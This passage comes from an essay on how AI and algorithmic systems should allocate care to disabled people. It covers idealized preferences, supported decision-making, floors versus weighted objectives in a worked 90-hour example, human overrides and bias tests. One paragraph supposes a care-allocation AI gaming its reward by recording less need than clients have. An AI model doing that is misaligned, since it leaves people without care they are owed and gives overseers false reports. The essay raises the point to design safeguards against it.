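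Kittay agrees but thinks this could make care sound like just preparation for reasoning, which Sesha may never do. She considers caring for someone a moral ability in its own right, and thinks that giving care recognizes the worth of the person who receives it. In her view, everyone is "some mother's child", meaning that someone devoted themselves to keeping that person alive, and this gives everyone an equal claim to be treated with dignity.

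Kittay accepts that, on this argument, an infant whom nobody had taken in or was prepared to care for would not yet have equal dignity in her strong sense. This is uncomfortable because such an infant seems to need the protection of equal dignity more than anyone. Martinič (2025), in *Evaluation of Eva Feder Kittay’s Framework on Cognitive Disabilities*, agrees with Kittay that people with cognitive disabilities have full moral status but objects that part of her argument works by excluding animals.

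A designer can accept Kittay's conclusion without her explanation of it. The designer can write an objective that gives every person the same standing and uses measures of ability only to find out what help each person needs. That objective still wouldn't determine how many hours of help Sesha should get when other people need help too.

### Wishes that a person might have had

Another approach is to let people define their own good by giving them what they want. But what people say they want can be based on mistaken beliefs. A person might refuse a wheelchair because he wrongly believes it will weaken his legs. Some theorists would therefore have an AI system act on *idealized preferences*, meaning what people would want under better conditions.

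The best-known version in AI is *coherent extrapolated volition*, which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. An AI system would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", then act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

Knowing more could help disabled people considerably. Members of the public who wrongly guess that life with a spinal injury is miserable would learn what it is like, and their extrapolated scores for it would rise. The condition "more the people we wished we were" also offers some protection to those who, like Barnes, don't regard disability as a misfortune and don't want to lose theirs.

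Thinking faster is a different kind of change because it alters a person's abilities, not only their information. If the system extrapolated Sesha until she could compare policies and read philosophy, it would be consulting someone who has never existed. Sesha cares about music and water, but that woman might care about books and elections. Kittay describes a smaller version of this mistake when she asks whether the director was simply attributing to Sesha the feelings of a non-disabled woman of her age. She adds that even a non-disabled woman might not have minded the towel.

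The extrapolated woman might also be horrified by Sesha's life and want it to end. The philosopher David Sobel raised a similar worry in 1994 about theories that define a person's good by what a fully informed version of them would want. That version might see an ordinary life the way many people imagine life after a severe brain injury. Peter Railton had suggested asking instead what the idealized person would want for themselves if they were going to be in the actual person's position. This is better, but the answer may still express the idealized person's sense of loss, which Sesha doesn't share.

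Requiring agreement doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system checks whether everyone would want to eliminate a certain cognitive disability. People who have the disability might be the most likely to object, but if extrapolation removes it, none of the extrapolated people will have it. Yudkowsky wanted agreement to be easier to block than to create, but that would protect a minority only if its members still objected after extrapolation.

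American courts have faced a version of this question under the doctrine of *substituted judgment*, in which a judge tries to make the decision that a person would make if they could. In 1976, doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability, had leukemia. Chemotherapy might have given him some more months but would have made him very ill. Most people who could choose chemotherapy accepted it. In 1977, the highest court in Massachusetts explained that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if he were competent, but taking into account that he was not. The court approved leaving the leukemia untreated because he would have suffered from the treatment without understanding why.

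The court considered the patient's actual experience, so it did not simply attribute other patients' preferences to him. But under the test, a judge must decide what the patient would choose if he both had and lacked the disability, and a judge who thought little of disabled lives could easily present that opinion as the patient's own. In a similar case in 1981, New York's highest court found the question unanswerable and compared it to asking whether it would be winter if it snowed all summer.

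### Supporting a decision instead of replacing it

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have the same legal capacity as everyone else. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, in *General comment No. 1* (2014), concludes that governments must abolish guardianship and other forms of substitute decision-making and replace them with supported decision-making, in which people get help to understand, make and communicate their own choices.

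Lena might ask a friend to explain a lease, or write down her wishes in case she later can't communicate them. Under the committee's rules, she could refuse the friend's help or end it at any time, and others could challenge a supporter who ignored her wishes. She would also keep the right to take risks and make mistakes. People must not be denied support because of how they communicate, even if very few others understand it.

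If serious effort fails to establish what a person wants, supporters should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of deciding what is in the person's best interests. For Sesha, this would mean starting from what makes her smile, turn away or become tense. An AI system could do the same. Heitzig and Potham mention a compatible change to their objective, which is to give more weight to goals that a person appears to have, and neither approach requires imagining Sesha without her disability.

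Many governments have not accepted the committee's position. When Australia and Canada joined the convention, both declared that they understood it to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The committee has not softened its view, and in 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025).

The governments have a point about people whose wishes are very hard to interpret. If Sesha needed surgery, a supporter could report that she dislikes hospitals, but someone else would have to decide whether that dislike should settle the matter. Calling the result her decision could make it harder to hold that person responsible. The legal scholar Skowron argues that people have mistaken the "best" interpretation of someone's will for the "true" one.

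An AI system that turns a non-speaking person's gestures into sentences could misrepresent that person. If it was trained mostly on other people's speech, it may produce a fluent request that the person never meant to make. Something similar happened with *facilitated communication*, in which a helper steadied a disabled person's hand at a keyboard. In the early 1990s, researchers showed the helper and the disabled person different pictures, and the typed answers named what the helper had seen. Most helpers believed the words were not their own. A developer could test an AI interpreter in a similar way, by showing the person something the system can't detect and checking whether the message changes.

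## Designing objectives that protect dependent and slow lives

An AI system could interpret everyone's wishes perfectly and still not have enough help to give them. Suppose a care agency has 90 hours of help a week for three people. To be safe, Faye needs 20 hours, Hugo needs 30 and Iris needs 50, a total of 100. The agency's designers could protect Iris, who needs the most hours, by giving her gains extra weight, guaranteeing everyone a minimum number of hours, forbidding the software to use certain facts, or requiring someone to adjust the result for her. A bad choice can leave her with fewer hours than she would get with no protection.

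### Ninety hours for three people

The agency might score each person by the share of their needed hours they receive, then add up the scores. One more hour raises Faye's share by 5 percentage points, Hugo's by 3.3 and Iris's by 2. To maximize the total, the software meets Faye's needs first, then Hugo's, and gives Iris the remaining 40 hours. The average share is 93%, but Iris is ten hours short, which perhaps leaves her one night a week with nobody to turn her in bed.

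Giving Iris's share a weight of 1.5 doesn't change the allocation. Once the weight passes 1.67, she gets all 50 hours and Hugo drops to 20, because weighting can shift the shortage to someone else but can't remove it.

| Rule | Faye (needs 20) | Hugo (needs 30) | Iris (needs 50) | People who are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of shares | 20 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| Iris's share counts double | 20 | 20 | 50 | 2 |
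| Mild priority (square roots) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| Largest product | 20 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| Strong priority (reciprocals) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| Leximin | 18 | 27 | 45 | 0 |
| Floors of 20, 30 and 50 | No answer | No answer | No answer | – |

The priority rules helped Sen's disabled man, but they do nothing for Iris. At 40 hours she already has 80% of what she needs, so the strong rule multiplies her next gain by 1/0.8², or 1.56, just under the 1.67 that would put her ahead of Hugo. Leximin gives everyone 90% of what they need. That may be the fairest division if going without the last 10% is merely uncomfortable, but if people are safe only when they get all the help they need, leximin makes three people unsafe instead of one.

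No division of 90 hours meets all three floors, so an optimization program returns "infeasible" and can also report the ten-hour shortfall. Someone with authority then has to find ten more hours, or decide who goes without them and take responsibility for that decision.

Programmers often avoid that output by letting the software go below a floor and adding a penalty when it does. If every missing hour carries the same penalty, all the ways of withholding ten hours score equally, and the choice may depend on whose name comes first in the file. If the penalty is the square of each person's missing hours, everyone loses three hours and 20 minutes, leaving everyone with too few hours to be safe. Either way, the software produces an answer, and the officials who set the budget may never hear that it was too small.

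A practical weakness of strict floors is that the software produces no allocation when it can't meet them all, and people still need help getting out of bed. The agency needs an interim arrangement, such as keeping everyone's present hours and paying for them from a reserve, and a date by which a named official must decide. Otherwise people could wait for months.

### What each protection guarantees

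| Protection | Form | Guarantee | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight | Multiply some people's gains before adding | Their gains count for more | Large enough gains to others can still outweigh them |
| Floor | Require a minimum for each person before maximizing | Every answer meets the minimum | There may be no answer, or officials may lower the minimum |
| Forbidden input | Bar the software from using a fact, or from using it against someone | Changing that fact alone can't lower the result | Other facts can stand in for it |
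| Duty to adjust | Require someone to change a result that doesn't fit the individual | A decision about that person's own case | It mostly helps people who can ask, and cost limits it |

Giving someone extra weight requires judging who is worse off. *An ethical analysis of clinical triage protocols and decision-making frameworks* points out that people without disabilities tend to assume that disabled people are worse off. A designer who gives Iris extra weight for being disabled makes the same assumption. It would be better to base the weight on the hours she is missing, and the weight would then also fall to zero once she has enough.

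Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, argues that concern for the worse off disappears once people are doing well enough. He imagines ten rich people at a welfare level of 80 and 10,000 super-rich people at 90, and a choice between a fine wine that would raise the first group by 2 and another that would raise the second group by 2. He finds it absurd to say that justice requires benefiting the merely rich. If he is right, a designer should use floors until everyone has enough, and could then distribute whatever is left to maximize total benefit.

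Forbidding an input helps Iris only if the designer forbids the right one. If the agency barred its software from considering anything connected with disability, including the hours people need, the software would probably give everyone 30 hours. Faye would then have 10 hours more than she needs, and Iris would be 20 hours short, twice her shortfall under the simple sum. It makes more sense to forbid one use of a fact. HHS did this when it barred discounting the value of years added to a disabled person's life but still allowed credit for improving someone's quality of life.

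Even when software is barred from using a certain fact, other facts can have the same effect, and nobody can check for this without knowing who is disabled. *Disability data futures* (Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about AI bias in general. An agency could let its auditors see the disability data but keep that data out of the software that sets the hours.

The duty to adjust comes from disability law, where employers and public services must make reasonable accommodations unless doing so would be an undue burden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) notes that the words "reasonable" and "undue" leave open how much anyone has to provide. Its example is a restaurant that lets wheelchair users in through the service entrance, which is cheap and gets them to a table but may treat them as second-class customers.

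An adjustment can sometimes remove the shortage. Suppose ten of Iris's 50 hours go to a second worker who helps lift her, and a ceiling hoist would let one worker do it safely. With the hoist she needs 40 hours, the three floors add up to 90, and everyone is safe. But the agency could get the same figures without buying the hoist, by declaring that 40 hours is enough. Its records should therefore show why a floor changed.

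These protections work best together. The agency would look for adjustments first, then set floors based on what people still need, bar the software from counting a disability against anyone, and add up benefits only after meeting the floors.

### A need that could absorb everything

Someone who needs a helper at all times requires 168 hours of help a week, nearly twice what the agency has. Critics of floors worry that meeting one person's very large need could use up everything available, as Stein argued against Nussbaum's threshold.

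In *The Foundations of Justice* (1986), the bioethicist Robert Veatch considered the case of Eddie, a child with a severe intellectual disability. He asked how much others owe Eddie when resources are limited and other people also have claims. Veatch thought that justice gives people a claim to an opportunity for equal well-being. That principle alone could mean spending more on Eddie for as long as it helped him. But Veatch treated justice as one of several considerations in deciding what is right. A synopsis from the bookseller Powell's says he concluded that the disadvantaged should have priority, but with "realistic limits to their claims".

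That answer is sensible, but a designer can't program a realistic limit until someone specifies it. *Disability bioethics and the commitment to equality* objects instead that Veatch describes disability as necessarily a state of weakness and neediness. If people treat Eddie's need as simply a fact about him, nobody will ask how much of it comes from how a school or a city works, and in the 90-hour example nobody would think of the hoist.

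Wong, in *Cognitive Disabilities and the Scope of Contractualist Justice*, calls the worry the "Bottomless Pit" problem and argues that it rests on two assumptions. One is that help is unlikely to enable a person to form goals and cooperate fairly with others. The other is that whatever one person receives, others lose. She thinks both are often false in education. A classroom with clearly marked routes and quiet areas can help every pupil, and students can learn by listening to a classmate's music lesson.

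Her evidence that experts underestimate people is mixed. Doctors once predicted that infants with Down syndrome would never walk, talk or dress themselves, and many grew up to do far more. But she also relies on a man whose college papers were produced through facilitated communication, a method in which helpers turned out to be producing the words, so the papers aren't evidence of what he could do.

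Wong's reply helps Eddie more than Iris. Care for Iris is almost certain to work, but an hour spent turning her in bed can't also be spent on Hugo. Iris's claim is limited, though, because safety takes a finite amount of help. Suppose a state pays for two million hours of care a week and 500 people need someone with them around the clock. Their floors take up 84,000 hours, or about 4%. A floor that guaranteed everyone the same well-being, or the same abilities, might have no such limit. Some treatments are still so expensive that a few patients could use up a large budget, and a state would need an openly stated limit for those.

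Federal law already sets a floor for American public schools, which must provide disabled children with a suitable education regardless of how much funding they receive. The law requires appropriate progress rather than the most progress possible, which helps keep the cost finite. But Congress underfunds this requirement. *An Unfunded IDEA* (Levin, 2026) reports that Congress provided $14 billion in 2024, far short of the intended $40 billion, and that districts have to make up any shortfall from their general budgets, which all children share.

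The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a dilemma about where to set floors. Some people may never reach a floor high enough for a decent life, but a floor low enough for everyone to reach may permit a miserable life. One way out is to drop the assumption that justice can only demand what is possible. Wong similarly writes that a just society may be "shockingly expensive" and that this is beside the point. This doesn't help an agency set a budget, but it does explain well what "infeasible" should mean. Even if providing Iris's ten hours is infeasible, the agency still owes them to her and should keep a record that it does.

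### Gaming, disclosure and privacy

Any rule that allocates hours by need gives people a reason to overstate their need. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a proposal to allocate kidneys by how many years of life a transplant would add. Patients whose kidneys failed while they were young would have been more likely to get a transplant, so the proposal would have given people with kidney trouble less reason to look after their kidneys.

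Agencies can game floors too, and they may have more to gain. An AI system rewarded for meeting every floor could raise its score by recording less need, for example by asking Iris whether she "manages" at night. A separate body should therefore set the floors, and the system that measures need should not be rewarded for staying within the budget.

Measuring need also means asking people for private information. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* reports interviews with 12 disabled Americans who had used AI assistants regularly. They tended to state a need instead of a diagnosis, for example by asking for a wheelchair-accessible date idea. Floors can also be based on stated needs. The agency has to know that lifting Iris takes two people, but may not need the reason.

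The participants liked not having to repeat themselves to an assistant with a memory, but information about their disabilities also turned up in conversations where it didn't belong. They wanted to control where it could be used, how long the company kept it and who could see it. They were less keen on deciding message by message, and four of the eight who discussed a switch for each message declined it. Most participants were experienced with technology, so other users might find even the broader controls hard to manage.

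Who receives the information also matters. In a 2026 American Foundation for the Blind survey cited in the interview study, 60% of respondents said they would prefer an AI reader to a human for sensitive documents if it neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images.

An agency can sometimes allocate aid without collecting personal data. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) cites a mathematical model in which choosing individuals by prediction works better than directing aid to whole units, such as neighborhoods or schools, only if inequality between the units is low and the budget is high. For example, an agency might pay for night staff in a building where many residents need them, without scoring each resident. That wouldn't help Iris if she were the only person on her street who needed care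 at night.

### When a person can overrule the result

The Australian dispute over home care was about whether assessors should have an override. Studies from other fields suggest that an override's value depends on what the person using it knows.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software scores reports of possible child abuse to help staff decide which to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a fault had caused it to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although nobody had told them which were which. They had other information about the families, just as an assessor who has visited Iris's home has other information about her.

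The evidence from bail decisions is less encouraging. Victoria Angelova and colleagues reported in 2023 that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to dramatic events. In Kentucky, Alex Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar risk score.

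None of this research concerned disability, but doctors ranked paralyzed men lower for ventilators, which suggests that the same thing could happen there. An agency could ask assessors to record relevant facts the software lacks, and later check whether their changes left people safer. It could also let assessors raise a client's hours on their own but require a second opinion to lower them. An increase for one client should not push another below their minimum.

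Appeals catch mistakes that assessors miss, but Wang and colleagues point out that a proper appeals process uses up much of the time and money that automation was supposed to save. They describe a Dutch algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data that the parents could not challenge. The government resigned over the scandal. Developers who claim that software will save money should therefore include the cost of appeals in their estimates.

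Medicaid generally continues existing services if someone appeals before a cut takes effect, but the cut may take effect only ten days after the notice. Someone who needs three weeks to write a letter could go without care while the appeal is pending, even if they eventually win. The agency could remove the need for a letter by automatically starting a review whenever a decision left someone below their floor.

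### Tests a developer could run

In a paired-case test, the developer writes two versions of each case that differ only in disability, keeping need and expected benefit the same, and compares the results. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs the disabled person gets fewer hours 60 times and more hours 20 times. If the 80 differences were random, they would split about evenly, and a gap this large would occur less than once in 10,000 tests. A second set of pairs should keep the disability the same and vary only recovery time, which the triage experiments didn't do.

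Suppose Iris answers an AI interviewer with an eye tracker, and she gets through only 14 of 20 questions because the interviewer moves on after a minute of silence. If the software treats the six unanswered questions as signs that she needs no help, it might record 35 hours of need instead of 50. The developer can repeat the interview with no time limit and see whether the result changes. The same test is worth running with the people who help train the system, since Tang and colleagues note that strict time limits on online piecework can shut disabled workers out.

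The agency learns more from knowing that one client is ten hours short than from an average of 93%, so the report should give the largest shortfalls as well as each group's error rate. Tang and colleagues explain that captioning software may invent more text for people who repeat sounds, while voice assistants more often cut off people whose speech gets blocked. Reporting on "people who stutter" as one group would mix the two problems.

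These reports will still miss people. In her part of *Disability data futures*, Bonnielin Swenor, who researches disability data, writes that common survey questions overlook many people with long COVID or psychiatric disabilities. None of 30 national surveys run by the US government had a procedure for making data collection accessible to disabled people. An agency should therefore also follow up with everyone who abandons an application, whether or not they have disclosed a disability.

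The developer should also test the floors by giving the software a budget too small to meet them. If the software returns a list of hours instead of reporting a shortage, someone has changed the floors from requirements into targets it can miss.

### What disabled participants asked for

*Cripping AI* is an argument about how to design AI, illustrated with three cases from its authors' earlier research with deaf, blind and stuttering people. Tang and colleagues don't say how many participants wanted each change. One of the four authors has experience of stuttering, and none is deaf.

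Many people who stutter wanted the option of captions that keep their repetitions and pauses, which captioning systems usually remove. They also helped write the rules for labeling recordings of stuttered speech, and judged the labels on their own speech by how useful those labels were for purposes such as captioning. Some cared less about the label on each stutter than about whether the captions made listeners aware of stuttering. People who stutter also checked a widely cited data set and disagreed with its labels in more than a quarter of the clips.

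Blind participants wanted details that sighted people's descriptions often leave out, such as the nutrition information on a package. Tang and colleagues suggest offering several descriptions from people with different expertise, because a car enthusiast and a designer notice different things about the same car. They also want developers to test these systems on real tasks, such as finding a particular photo, instead of scoring each description against a single correct answer.

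Asking users whether they are satisfied isn't always enough. In a Chinese survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers, fewer than 10% could fully understand the sign language interpretation on television, yet developers have often used interpreters' signing as the standard for their software. The deaf scholar Maartje De Meulder warns that people who have put up with poor interpreters all their lives may also put up with a poor signing avatar. Tang and colleagues therefore want linguists and interpreters to take part in the testing alongside deaf people.

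They also warn that tailoring a system to one person can create more work for that person, who may have to record hours of speech before the software understands them. A developer who measures only improved accuracy will miss this extra work.

These requests support a duty to adjust much more strongly than they support any particular way of adding up benefits. Keeping one person's stutters in the captions takes little from anyone else, so the participants had no reason to say how they would divide 90 hours among people who need 100.

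### The case for refusing to optimize

Williams thinks repairs like these start too late. Williams has no interest in fairer ways to choose whom a system harms, and judges a system by what it does, whatever its designers intended. They also think people turn to AI to escape responsibility for hard decisions. On this view, a formula that decides which client goes without care is wrong even if it treats disabled and non-disabled clients alike, because nobody should use a formula to make that decision.

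Williams supports this with the deaths of Carrie Ann Lucas, Bill Peace and Michael Hickson, disabled people whom Williams describes as having been denied care. Lucas, a lawyer and activist, died in 2019 after UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for the antibiotic her doctor had ordered. Peace, a bioethicist who used a wheelchair, recalled that in 2010 doctors recommended ending treatment for a pressure sore, which he survived. But Williams doesn't show that software made any of these decisions, and in Peace's case the recommendation came from doctors. The examples are good evidence of prejudice in medicine, and they are also a reason to worry about what happens when a hospital has no written rule and leaves the decision to its staff.

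In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang and colleagues object to systems that use machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, chose eight such systems to examine closely, and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight. They conclude that people should presume these systems illegitimate until the developers justify them.

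One flaw is that many outcomes are hard to predict. The health software company Epic said that its tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When outside researchers tested it in 2021, it scored 0.63. Another flaw is that even an accurate prediction may not be enough to decide what to do. If a forecast correctly shows that Omar will take 50 weeks to walk again, someone still has to decide whether he should have a place in rehabilitation.

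Wang and colleagues exclude rules that people write by hand, so their argument doesn't cover the Arkansas and Australian care formulas. It also wouldn't cover floors based on an assessor's account of what Iris needs now, though it would cover floors based on a machine's prediction of what she will need next year. They don't claim that everything they exclude is legitimate. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a later group that includes all four of them, treat predictive systems as interventions in people's lives that researchers should evaluate by their effects, not only by their accuracy.

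Defenders of optimization reply that without a formula, somebody still has to ration the hours, perhaps by favoring clients who complain most or whose families have political connections, and outsiders can't inspect how they decided. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment can be noisy, costly and biased, and that officials often write rules without defining their goals precisely or testing whether the rules achieve them. But they point out that simple formulas a person can work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. An agency can therefore give up machine predictions and still have a rule that Iris's lawyer can check.

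Better prediction may also be a poor use of money when the main problem is a lack of help. In the 90-hour example, the agency already knows exactly what everyone needs but is still ten hours short. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) compares the benefit of slightly improving a prediction with that of helping slightly more people. It proves, for a simplified model, that expanding access does far more good when resources are very scarce and the existing predictions are at least somewhat informative. The two options may not cost the same, so an agency would still have to compare prices. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) similarly concludes that prediction isn't always the most important part of helping those most in need.

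Williams doesn't reject all technology. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, describes Williams's book of the same name as objecting to automation that people in power impose on everyone else. In the interview *Disability and the Metaeugenic Heart of AI*, Williams says tools built to fill a gap in services should make the gap more visible and move the public to close it. Software that reports a ten-hour shortage could do that if the agency published the report.

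Someone must still decide who goes without help until the extra hours arrive. Williams would not leave that decision to an optimizer, and with floors an official makes it. The official may be no fairer than a formula, but if the agency records each decision and its reasons, Iris's lawyer will be able to prove it if she is the one who goes short year after year.
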